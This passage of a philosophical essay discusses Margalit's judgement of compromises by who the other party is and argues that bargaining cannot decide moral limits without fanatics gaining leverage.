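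Margalit also judges a compromise partly by who the other party is. He condemns the Munich agreement of 1938 largely because it was a deal with Hitler, but he defends the wartime alliance with Stalin. In his view, Stalin's rule was monstrous, but Nazism attacked the idea of a shared humanity, on which morality depends. This judgement is defensible, but no bargaining rule could have produced it.

If the parties bargained over all these limits, the fanatics would have a say in whether their own wish to punish should count, and with a lottery as the fallback, they could demand large concessions for giving it up. So somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as cruelty, whose welfare matters and what people deserve, which are the kinds of moral question that bargaining was meant to let people leave open.
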